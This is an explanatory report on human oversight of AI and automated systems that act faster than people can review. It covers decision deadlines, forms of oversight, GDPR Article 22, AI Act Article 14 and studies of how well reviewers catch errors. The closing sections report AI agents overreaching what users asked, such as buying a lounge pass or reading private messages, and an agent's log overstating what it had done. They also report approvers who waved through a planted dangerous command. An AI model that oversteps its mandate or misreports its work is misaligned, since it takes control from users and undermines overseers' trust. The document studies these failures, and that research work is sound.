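# Human oversight of AI systems that act too fast for human review

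## Deadlines, review time and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation must assign particular people who are able both to monitor the system and to intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In a familiar example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has marked and then decides what to tell the patient. She has at least a few minutes, and nothing happens to the patient until she has finished. Some automated systems act too quickly for a person to review their decisions first.

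The software that matches riders with drivers at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, acts too fast for human review. Every few seconds it collects the waiting requests and the free drivers and computes which driver should go to which rider. It has to handle thousands of requests a minute. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes no step at which a Lyft employee approves a match before the driver sees it. A bad match delays somebody by a few minutes. Software also makes decisions about money, road safety and electricity supply that people learn about only afterwards, if at all, and mistakes there can do much more harm.

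### When review before action is possible

Two lengths of time settle whether a person can check an action before it happens. The decision deadline, *T*, is the time after which the action is useless, or much less useful, because the situation has moved on. The review time is the time a competent person needs to deal with the case. It has four parts: noticing that there is a case, understanding it, deciding what to do, and carrying the decision out so that it takes effect. Review before action is possible only if

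*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(carry out) ≤ *T*

with both clocks starting at the moment the case arises.

Deciding takes up only part of review time, but the other parts are easy to overlook. Suppose a dispatcher needs five seconds to spot a request, fifteen to read the map, two to choose between two drivers and one to press the button. Her review time is 23 seconds, and a ten-second deadline would pass while she was still reading the map. Halving her decision time would save one second.

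Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop with much the same steps: people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Their conditions for doing each step well also explain what slows it down. People take longer to notice a problem when the relevant signs arrive late or are scattered across several systems. Assessing the risk depends on training and on whether anyone has written down what counts as a problem. Clear guidelines on when to step in shorten the decision. Something as simple as a missing access permission can stall the intervention.

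Some of the delay depends on the reviewers rather than the individual case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) at the firms developing the most advanced models, proposes measuring the "time-to-review-and-patch" of the people in charge. When monitoring software raises many alarms at once, reviewers can become saturated, and review then comes too late even if every alarm was correct. When an agent hands a task over to a person, that person may answer the alarm before understanding what is happening. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the time to acknowledgment separately from the time to competent control.

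Average review times can mislead, because a reviewer who meets the deadline on a typical case may miss it on an unusual one. Unusual cases take longest to understand, and they are the reason an organisation wants a reviewer, so the reviewer has to be able to meet the deadline on those cases.

Human review is possible only when there is enough time for it, but having the time does not show that review is worthwhile. Nor does a shortage of time show that an action is safe to leave to software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI models, makes time-criticality one of five criteria for how much autonomy to allow, along with consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure to attackers.

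### Where the deadline comes from

Physics sets some deadlines. Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to balance at every moment, and when a large power station fails, the grid's frequency begins to fall at once. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a decision to brake for a pedestrian has a deadline of a second or two at most. Operators can allow more time by lowering the car's speed, since a car at half the speed covers half the distance each second. But once the car is moving at a given speed, nobody can give the reviewer more time.

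Other people set a second kind of deadline, through their patience or through competition. A waiting rider will eventually cancel or open a rival's app. This limit is softer than a physical one because each further delay loses only some riders. Platforms already use this leeway. Lyft's software may hold back a request to find a better match, and *Timing the Match* (2025), a study of ride-hailing and shared rides, treats the moment of matching as something to optimise, with unmatched requests passing into the next batch. The few seconds between batches are therefore partly the company's choice, within the limit riders set. That limit probably leaves room for a few more seconds of computation, but hardly for a person to study each of several thousand requests a minute.

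Competition can set a shorter deadline than patience does. Ghanem recalls the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a tournament run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which programs found, exploited and patched software flaws in seconds with no person involved. The speed of such an attacker sets the defender's deadline. Among businesses, a firm that pauses alone loses the customer, but if the rivals share a regulator, a common rule could in principle lengthen the deadline for all of them.

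The third source is the operator's own choice. Ismail (2025), in *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage*, reported that a man returned a Volkswagen to a Hertz location in Atlanta with a one-inch scuff on one wheel. Minutes later he received notice of $440 in charges, after an automated scanner had detected the mark. Nothing required Hertz to bill him that quickly, since the scuff would have looked the same the next morning, and other companies seem to manage without that speed. Relying on press reports, the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote in a letter to Hertz that some competitors have staff review scanner-flagged damage before billing anyone, and that Hertz was "apparently" the only American rental company to send out damage assessments with no human review.

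An action that misses this third kind of deadline still achieves its purpose, unlike one that misses either of the other two. A late correction to the grid does not stop the fall in frequency, and a late match comes after the rider has gone, but a late damage charge is for the same amount and rests on the same photographs. The operator can therefore lengthen *T* until the four parts of the review time fit inside it, though this adds reviewers' wages and delays payment. An operator that says such a system acts too fast for human review is presenting its own decision as a constraint.

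In a statement that Fox News printed in *Schlossberg unveils plan to crack down on 'new frontier' of AI* (2026), Hertz argued that digital inspections protect customers from charges for damage that did not occur during their rental, and allow "faster, fairer resolution" when damage did occur. The argument for speed has some merit, because a renter who is still beside the car can check the wheel. According to the Oversight Committee's letter, customers complained that the assessment often reached them only after they had left. The deadline of some minutes applies to notifying the renter, however, so Hertz could send the photographs at once and the bill after an employee had looked at them.

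The same inequality applies to the person affected, who also has to notice, understand, decide and act. Hertz offered the Atlanta renter $52 off if he paid within two days and $32.50 off if he paid within a week. When he emailed to question the charge, he learned that a reply could take up to ten days. Senator Richard Blumenthal, in a letter to the company (Blumenthal, 2025), gave the figure as ten business days, or two weeks. Either way, the discounts could expire before he had the information he needed to decide whether to dispute the bill. Hertz had set both his deadline and most of his review time.

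The table gives orders of magnitude only. The entries for driving and the grid are rough physical estimates.

| Setting | What sets the deadline | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car braking for an obstacle | Physics | Fractions of a second to seconds |
| Battery responding to a fall in grid frequency | Physics | Seconds or less |
| Matching a rider with a driver | The rider's patience, and within it the platform's choice | Seconds to a few minutes |
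| Charging a renter for damage to a car | The operator's choice | Minutes in the Hertz case; days would do |

### Three forms of oversight

In the strictest form of oversight, which specialists usually call "human in the loop", no action takes effect until a person has approved it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that screens candidates for a clinical trial, where a researcher confirms the selection after considering each patient's health and medical history. The condition above applies directly to this form.

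Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. A reviewer with this bias can appear to meet a short deadline because she spends almost no time understanding the case and accepts whatever the machine outputs.

The label on an oversight arrangement is weak evidence of how it works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if people approve an AI agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy gives it. The paper proposes collecting evidence, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Approval times much shorter than a competent person needs to read the case would be a bad sign.

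Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. It handles most reports alone and passes on those it cannot, for instance when it is unclear how serious the effect was. Because actions take effect without the supervisor's approval, she has no deadline for each one, but her review time determines how many more take effect before she can stop a fault. If a system takes *r* actions a minute and she needs *R* minutes to notice a fault, understand it, decide and halt the system, roughly *r* × *R* further actions take effect in the meantime. At 2,000 matches a minute, a review time of five minutes allows 10,000 matches under a faulty rule. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls this interval a temporary and unintentional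 handoff of control to the machine, and warns that with fast agents a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences. Whether supervision is good enough therefore depends on how much harm those *r* × *R* actions can do and how much of it people can undo.

The third form is oversight of the system. People set its goals and limits and review its overall results, without judging single actions as they happen. At Lyft, for example, staff decide what the matching software should optimize for, such as short pickup times. They tested a new version in weeks of experiments across most of Lyft's markets before the company adopted it everywhere in 2021. None of this work has to be done within a few seconds. Gaube and colleagues call a similar activity "systemic oversight" and distinguish it from real-time oversight because it often draws on data from days or weeks of operation. It can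 also reveal problems that checking each case may miss. For example, worse treatment of one group shows up across many decisions but may be invisible in any one of them.

Terms for human oversight are used inconsistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić have a third category, "human in command", for people who hold ultimate authority over a system's objectives, which sounds like oversight of the system. But in their example, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects software's predictions about safety in a trial, which is approval before action. What a person must do before an action takes effect is a safer guide to the form of oversight than its name.

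Kandikatla and Radeljić choose the form of oversight by risk, with approval for medium or high risk and supervision for low risk. This is sensible as an aim but hard to apply when the risk is high and the deadline short. When a driverless car has to brake for a pedestrian, for example, the stakes are very high, but no one could approve the decision in time. They acknowledge that review causes delay in emergencies and reply that oversight should be proportionate to risk, but a review that takes 23 seconds still cannot meet a two-second deadline. An operator who wants human judgement in such a case can keep the system out of use, change the situation to lengthen the deadline (by slowing the car, for instance), or have people decide beforehand what the system may and may not do.

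## Systems that advise and systems that act

An advisory system's output changes nothing until a person acts on it, while an executing system's output takes effect without further human action. If a reviewer misses a deadline, the only consequence with an advisory system is a delay, but an executing system carries out its decision without her review.

A system acts if its output takes effect without any further human action, and otherwise it advises. By this test, a complex medical model whose report sits in a doctor's inbox advises, while a simple timer that turns off the heating at eleven acts.

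Whether a system advises or acts depends on which of its outputs is being considered. Lyft's matching software acts when it offers a ride to one driver and not another, because no employee has to send the offer, even though the ride takes place only if a driver agrees. Similarly, software that hides the lowest-ranked half of a pile of job applications doesn't hire or reject anyone, but the hiding takes effect by itself, and a manager who does nothing will never read those applications. If a bank's staff do nothing, a loan applicant gets no loan, whatever the software recommended. Whether the software acts in that case depends on whether a refusal goes out to her without staff involvement or her application stays open until somebody deals with it.

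### From a suggestion to an unreported action

Suppose a shop employee calls in sick at seven in the morning, and software looks for someone to cover the nine o'clock shift. In the most cautious arrangement, the software suggests Ana, and the manager decides whether to book her. If the manager does nothing, the shift stays empty.

The software could instead write Ana's name into the rota as a default, which takes effect at eight unless the manager changes it. This can look just like a suggestion, because in both cases the manager sees a name already filled in. But a suggestion requires her to press "confirm", while this rota goes out at eight by itself, so the software is acting after a delay, as some rent-setting software does when it accepts its own recommended rents.

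With a veto period, the software messages the manager that it will book Ana in ten minutes unless the manager objects. Under a default, the manager would have to think to check the rota herself. The software could also book Ana at once and tell the manager afterwards. Or it could tell the manager nothing, and she would find out when she next opened the rota or when Ana arrived for work.

Only the suggestion counts as advice under the do-nothing test. The other four arrangements count as actions, though they leave the manager with very different amounts of control.

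Researchers who study how people work with machines have long drawn finer distinctions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for her, then informs her always (level 7), only if she asks (level 8), or only if it decides to (level 9). At level 10 it acts without regard to her.

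Under the do-nothing test, the dividing line falls between levels 5 and 6. The manager's work may be nearly the same at both levels, since she reads a message about Ana and either presses a button or doesn't. But if she does nothing, the system holds off at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

| Arrangement | If nobody does anything | What the manager can do | Level in Parasuraman and colleagues |
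|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The shift stays empty | Accept it, change it or ignore it | 2 to 5 |
| Default accepted unless changed | Ana gets the shift at eight | Change it before eight, if she looks | Closest to 6 |
| Action after a veto period | Ana gets the shift in ten minutes | Object within ten minutes | 6 |
| Action reported afterwards | Ana has the shift | Cancel it, after Ana has heard | 7 |
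| Action not reported | Ana has the shift | Cancel it, once she finds out | 8 to 10 |

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Software that marks a scan for a radiologist automates much of the analysis and none of the action. An infusion pump automates the action, delivering a dose that a doctor has chosen. Lyft's software performs all four functions.

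The do-nothing test covers only the last function, acting, so it can miss much of a machine's influence. If the shop's software mistakenly leaves Ben off the list of available staff, the manager may approve Ana without learning that Ben was free and wanted the hours. The manager still approves the booking before it takes effect, as the strictest form of oversight requires, but the software has already narrowed her choice.

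### Where the test gives awkward answers

People may nearly always accept an advisory system's advice. If a manager has pressed "confirm" every morning for a year without reading the system's recommendation, her approval has become a formality. A Mondaq commentary on AI agents describes automation bias as a predictable response to reliable software. When a system is right 99.7 percent of the time, doubting any particular output can feel irrational.

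The commentary's illustrative figure also shows why a high acceptance rate is poor evidence of bad review. About three in 1,000 outputs from such a system would be wrong, so a perfect reviewer would accept about 997 and a reviewer who read nothing would accept all 1,000. The organisation could not reliably tell the two reviewers apart from a month of approvals. It would learn more by inserting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches.

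Even if the manager's review is worthless, it is more accurate to call the system advisory with failed review than executing, because the two kinds of system fail differently and need different remedies. When the manager is ill, an advisory system stops and shifts go unfilled, while an executing system keeps booking people. Her employer can fix the failed review by giving her more time or fewer cases, without changing what the software can do.

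A veto period that is too short to use raises the opposite problem. The test correctly classes the system as acting, but the word "veto" implies a control that the manager does not have. Her ten minutes start when the message goes out and have to cover all four parts of review time. If she usually takes fifteen minutes to see her phone in the morning, the software in practice acts first and reports afterwards. The shop could detect this by counting objections that arrive after the period ends. It could then lengthen the period, or change the rule so that the request lapses if she does not answer. The better rule depends on whether an empty shift or a wrong booking does more harm.

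The third awkward case involves two organisations. A credit agency calculates a score and sends it to a bank, which decides whether to lend. The agency can say that it only supplies information, because the score alone changes nothing. But if the bank's software rejects every applicant below a certain score, the two systems together refuse the loan without anybody doing anything, so the test has to cover the whole chain. If a clerk makes the refusal and almost always follows the score, the chain is formally advisory, and the clerk probably does not know how the agency calculated the score. A case of this kind reached the EU's highest court, under a law that does not use the do-nothing test.

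### "Solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the rule applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour), and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples of such decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

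Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the court read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

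Those safeguards can operate after the decision has taken effect, so where an exception applies, Article 22 does not require anyone to approve a decision beforehand. A company may let its software act within seconds, as long as a person deals with the case properly when the customer asks.

The word "solely" causes more difficulty. Read literally, it would let a company escape Article 22 by paying an employee to click "approve" on every decision. Courts have looked at what the employee can really do. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber lost on three of them because it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

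Article 22 and the do-nothing test can therefore classify the same system differently. A formally advisory system may fall under Article 22 if human approval is only a formality. Many executing systems fall outside it because they do not evaluate a person or because their effect is too small. A battery that responds to the grid's frequency, for example, makes no decision about a person. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did include ride assignment among the automated decisions of Uber and its competitor Ola, according to Biber (2024) in *Between Humans and Machines*, though the effect of a single ride offer going to another driver may seem too small to count.

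### When a score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score, the probability that a person will repay, by comparing the person with groups who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself count as an automated decision.

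The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and both the calculation and the profiling were plainly automatic. The Wiesbaden court had also found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases, and on those facts producing the score was the decision.

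Much of the reasoning concerns how the opposite answer would have left the applicant unable to get an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its score, and the bank generally could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

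Under the do-nothing test, SCHUFA's score is advice whenever a bank employee has to act on it. The CJEU drew the line earlier, at the point where the outcome is already settled in practice. This rule is better for applicants, who care little which firm formally turned them down, but harder for businesses to apply, because whether the agency has made a decision depends on how its customers behave. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, the score counted as a decision because of the finding that low scores nearly always led to refusal. It seems to follow that the same score could be a decision when it goes to one bank and only information when it goes to a bank that studies each application. The court accepted "almost all cases" as enough but set no percentage.

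How far the ruling applies within a single company is also uncertain. The court worried about a gap in protection because the case involved three parties, and the firm that held the explanation denied making the decision. That gap is much smaller when a company's software advises its own staff, because the company both holds the information and makes the decision. A court could still find the advice decisive, or it could ask the older question of whether the employee's review was genuine.

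The ruling still allows credit scores of this kind, but only under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, but the EU has not adopted the change. The proposal mainly concerns when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. At present, a person who challenges such a decision can argue that it was not necessary because an employee could have made it equally well. Under the Commission's text, which Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* summarises, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

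The change would matter most where the operator set the deadline itself. Such an operator can hardly show that no employee could have made the decision, but under the proposal this would count against it much less. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rule to the case of the deactivated drivers. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary even if a person could have done the work.

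The member states have been more cautious about the wording. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council's note on the next draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the prohibition and its limited exceptions would stay. But that draft kept the Commission's point that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it. The point appears in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law.

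The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), described that step as still to come on 24 November. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it apply.

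### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" systems, whether they advise or act. The Act identifies these systems mainly by what people use them for.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

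Paragraph 4, the most concrete, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column of the table shows how each ability applies to a system that acts every few seconds.

| What overseers must be able to do | With a very fast executing system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Possible from alarms and overall results |
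| Stay aware of automation bias | Matters most when people approve outputs or take advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Usually possible only afterwards, from records |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Often only switching it off or reversing the output is left |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Possible, but further actions take effect first |

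None of this requires anyone to approve each output. Paragraph 4 concerns what people are able to do, and the power to "reverse" an output makes sense only if some outputs have already taken effect. Paragraph 5 supports this reading because it requires approval before action for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows an exception in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

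There is an argument for a stricter reading. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation", but someone who learns of an irreversible action a second after it happened could not disregard, override or reverse it. She could only press the stop button to protect others from the same harm. It is doubtful that people can "effectively" oversee such a system, as paragraph 1 requires. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. By that standard, a provider would have to show that limits built in beforehand had made irreversible harm unlikely, because the overseer could not prevent it. The courts have not had a chance to settle the point because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

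Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who may watch the screen but needs a superior's permission to stop the software would probably lack the necessary authority.

### Which uses count as high-risk, and from when

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. Unlike the GDPR changes, that part is already law. The Council approved it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including work management and critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates start in August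 2028, a date that Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles* also gives.

In employment, Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers software used to recruit and select people, to make decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, and to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The condition on task allocation affects which fast systems are covered. A program that gives each ride to the nearest free driver does not obviously meet it, but one that favours drivers who have accepted more rides in the past probably does. The Act's recitals extend the employment category to people who work through platforms, for whom the Platform Work Directive has separate rules on human review. Annex III also lists credit scoring of individuals, so an agency like SCHUFA is subject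 to both the Act and the GDPR.

Some listed uses are exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption might cover software that only sorts files for a clerk, but it never covers software that profiles people, however little that software decides. Like the SCHUFA judgment, the exemption depends on how much the software influences a decision, not on whether it acts on its own output.

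For critical infrastructure, the list covers only AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The recitals describe such components as protecting people, property or the infrastructure itself, and give the monitoring of water pressure as an example. Software that prevents a power line from overloading would probably count, but it is much less clear that software that charges and discharges household batteries to profit from changes in electricity prices would, even if it switches thousands of them within seconds. Driverless cars mostly fall under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

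## Why people cannot review every fast action

The case for letting fast software act without prior review has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The action loses its value after a deadline.
2. Competent review takes longer than the deadline allows, or cases arrive faster than reviewers can take them.
3. Waiting for review costs more than the errors that review would prevent.
4. Oversight must therefore move to before or after the action.

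Premises 1 and 2 show only that human review would come late. An operator could still choose to wait for it and give up some of the action's value, so the argument needs premise 3 to rule that out. The argument also assumes that the operator will use the system, so someone who accepts all three premises can still conclude that software should not make decisions that nobody has time to review.

### Delay and volume

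Premise 2 covers two problems that need different remedies, and the first is the number of decisions. Suppose software makes 3,000 decisions a minute and a competent person needs 20 seconds to review each. Every minute then creates 60,000 seconds of work, enough to occupy 1,000 people without pause. Reviewing around the clock would take about 4,200 employees working 40-hour weeks. That would be far too expensive to be worthwhile for matching riders with drivers, but a company could in principle pay for it.

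Now suppose that each decision also has a deadline of five seconds. A reviewer who starts immediately still finishes 15 seconds late. Her 999 colleagues cannot prevent this, because hiring more reviewers increases the number of decisions they can review but does not make each review faster.

Volume can also cause delay when each case would meet the deadline by itself. For a single reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a case spends in the system, from its arrival to her decision:

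*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of cases she can handle a minute and *λ* the number that arrive. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that the time they need varies widely around the average, and that she takes them in order. At 20 seconds a case, *μ* is 3.

| Cases arriving per minute | Share of time she is busy | Average time in the system | Cases that take over a minute |
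|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% | 26 seconds | 10% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 40 seconds | 22% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3.3 minutes | 74% |
| 2.9 | 97% | 10 minutes | 90% |
| 3 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

When cases arrive at 2.7 a minute, each takes an average of 3.3 minutes to finish, including the wait, though the reviewer works on it for only 20 seconds. With a one-minute deadline, she would be late about three times in four. If each case arrived when she was free, she could finish 19 in 20 on time. To meet the deadline nine times in ten, her employer would have to leave her idle for more than three-quarters of her shift. A large team with one shared queue needs proportionally much less slack, because someone is nearly always about to finish. Adding a few dozen people to the 1,000 would keep the waits short.

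Twenty seconds is also optimistic when a reviewer has to compare an action with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of how people approve AI agents' actions, compares displays that show little more than the request with displays that add the relevant policy and the agent's history. A reviewer who needs that history to see the harm takes longer on each case, and the number of reviewers needed rises in proportion.

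### The cost of waiting

Review before action is worth its cost if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *K*

Here *p* is the share of the software's actions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *H* is the harm she prevents by catching one. *D* is the cost of delaying one action, including her pay. She also wrongly overrides a share *q* of the correct actions, at a cost of *K* each. Premise 3 is true when the right-hand side is larger.

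Suppose a company uses software to pay its suppliers, one payment in 100 is wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $200. A reviewer who catches half of these errors saves an average of $1.00 per payment. If the delay costs 50 cents per payment and the reviewer blocks 2 percent of correct payments at $20 each, review costs about 90 cents per payment. The net saving is only about 10 cents, and review would lose money if the reviewer caught fewer than about 45 percent of the errors.

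When review would finish after the deadline, the loss from delay, *D*, is the whole value of the action. For a driverless car's emergency braking, no reviewer could prevent enough errors to make up for this loss.

Rare disasters can make premise 3 false. If one action in 100,000 causes $50 million of damage, a reviewer who catches only one in ten of these errors saves an average of $50 per action, which justifies a long delay. But nobody knows *p* accurately for events this rare, and an operator that wants to act quickly has an incentive to assume it is low.

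The inequality also adds up losses that fall on different people. Delay mostly hurts the operator and its customers, while the harm may fall on a tenant, a driver or a pedestrian who has no say in the decision. An operator that counts only its own losses will conclude too often that premise 3 is true.

### How much reviewers catch

Researchers have studied fast human intervention most thoroughly in cars that partly drive themselves, where the driver has to take back control when the automation reaches its limits. These are about the most favourable conditions for fast review, because the driver has only one case to deal with and is already at the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed average take-over times from 129 studies, partly by comparing conditions within the same study. Drivers took over faster in urgent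 situations, after earlier practice in the same experiment, and when they could hear or feel the warning. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

A buzzer helps drivers notice sooner, so designers control some of the review time. The effect of urgency is harder to interpret. Drivers hurry when they must, so their take-over time may show how quickly they moved rather than how long they needed to understand the road. Liang et al. (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, summarise the meta-analysis as showing that drivers with more time generally take over later and better. But Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, cautioned in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that it had measured take-over time, not quality.

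They added that the averages hide drivers who took much longer, and that collisions occur among these outliers. The meta-analysis also found that the spread of times rises with the average. So when the average driver is slow, the slowest are probably much slower still, and a time allowance based on the average leaves out the people most likely to crash.

People do not always use the time they have. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, recounts an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of participants let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. In another experiment, students followed a robot away from the fire exits during a simulated emergency. Both are cases of automation bias. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests that this bias can build up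 at work because each satisfactory result makes people rely on a system a little more, while serious failures may be too rare to correct this reliance. The paper uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for its users. It originally asked them to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so careful users could in principle approve this many.

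Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5 percent did so after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through six that testers had refused.

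Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer with her own files at risk might read more carefully. But low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as well, because the stakes were just as low at the start. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, the payment reviewer described above would save 27 cents per payment and still cost about 90 cents.

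Many users have stopped reviewing each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Some of the increase may be because people who dislike letting an agent act without approval never reach 750 sessions. The study also found that when other companies' agents ran on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this drop partly to complex tasks having more steps, which makes approving each one less practical.

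Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 percent of this overreach and spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole day, or about eight seconds per action. The 40.3 percent somewhat overstates their carelessness, because 30 of them approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the share is about 32 percent.

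Better displays may speed up review without improving it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants and the agent tried to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed this, although the cart held only two.

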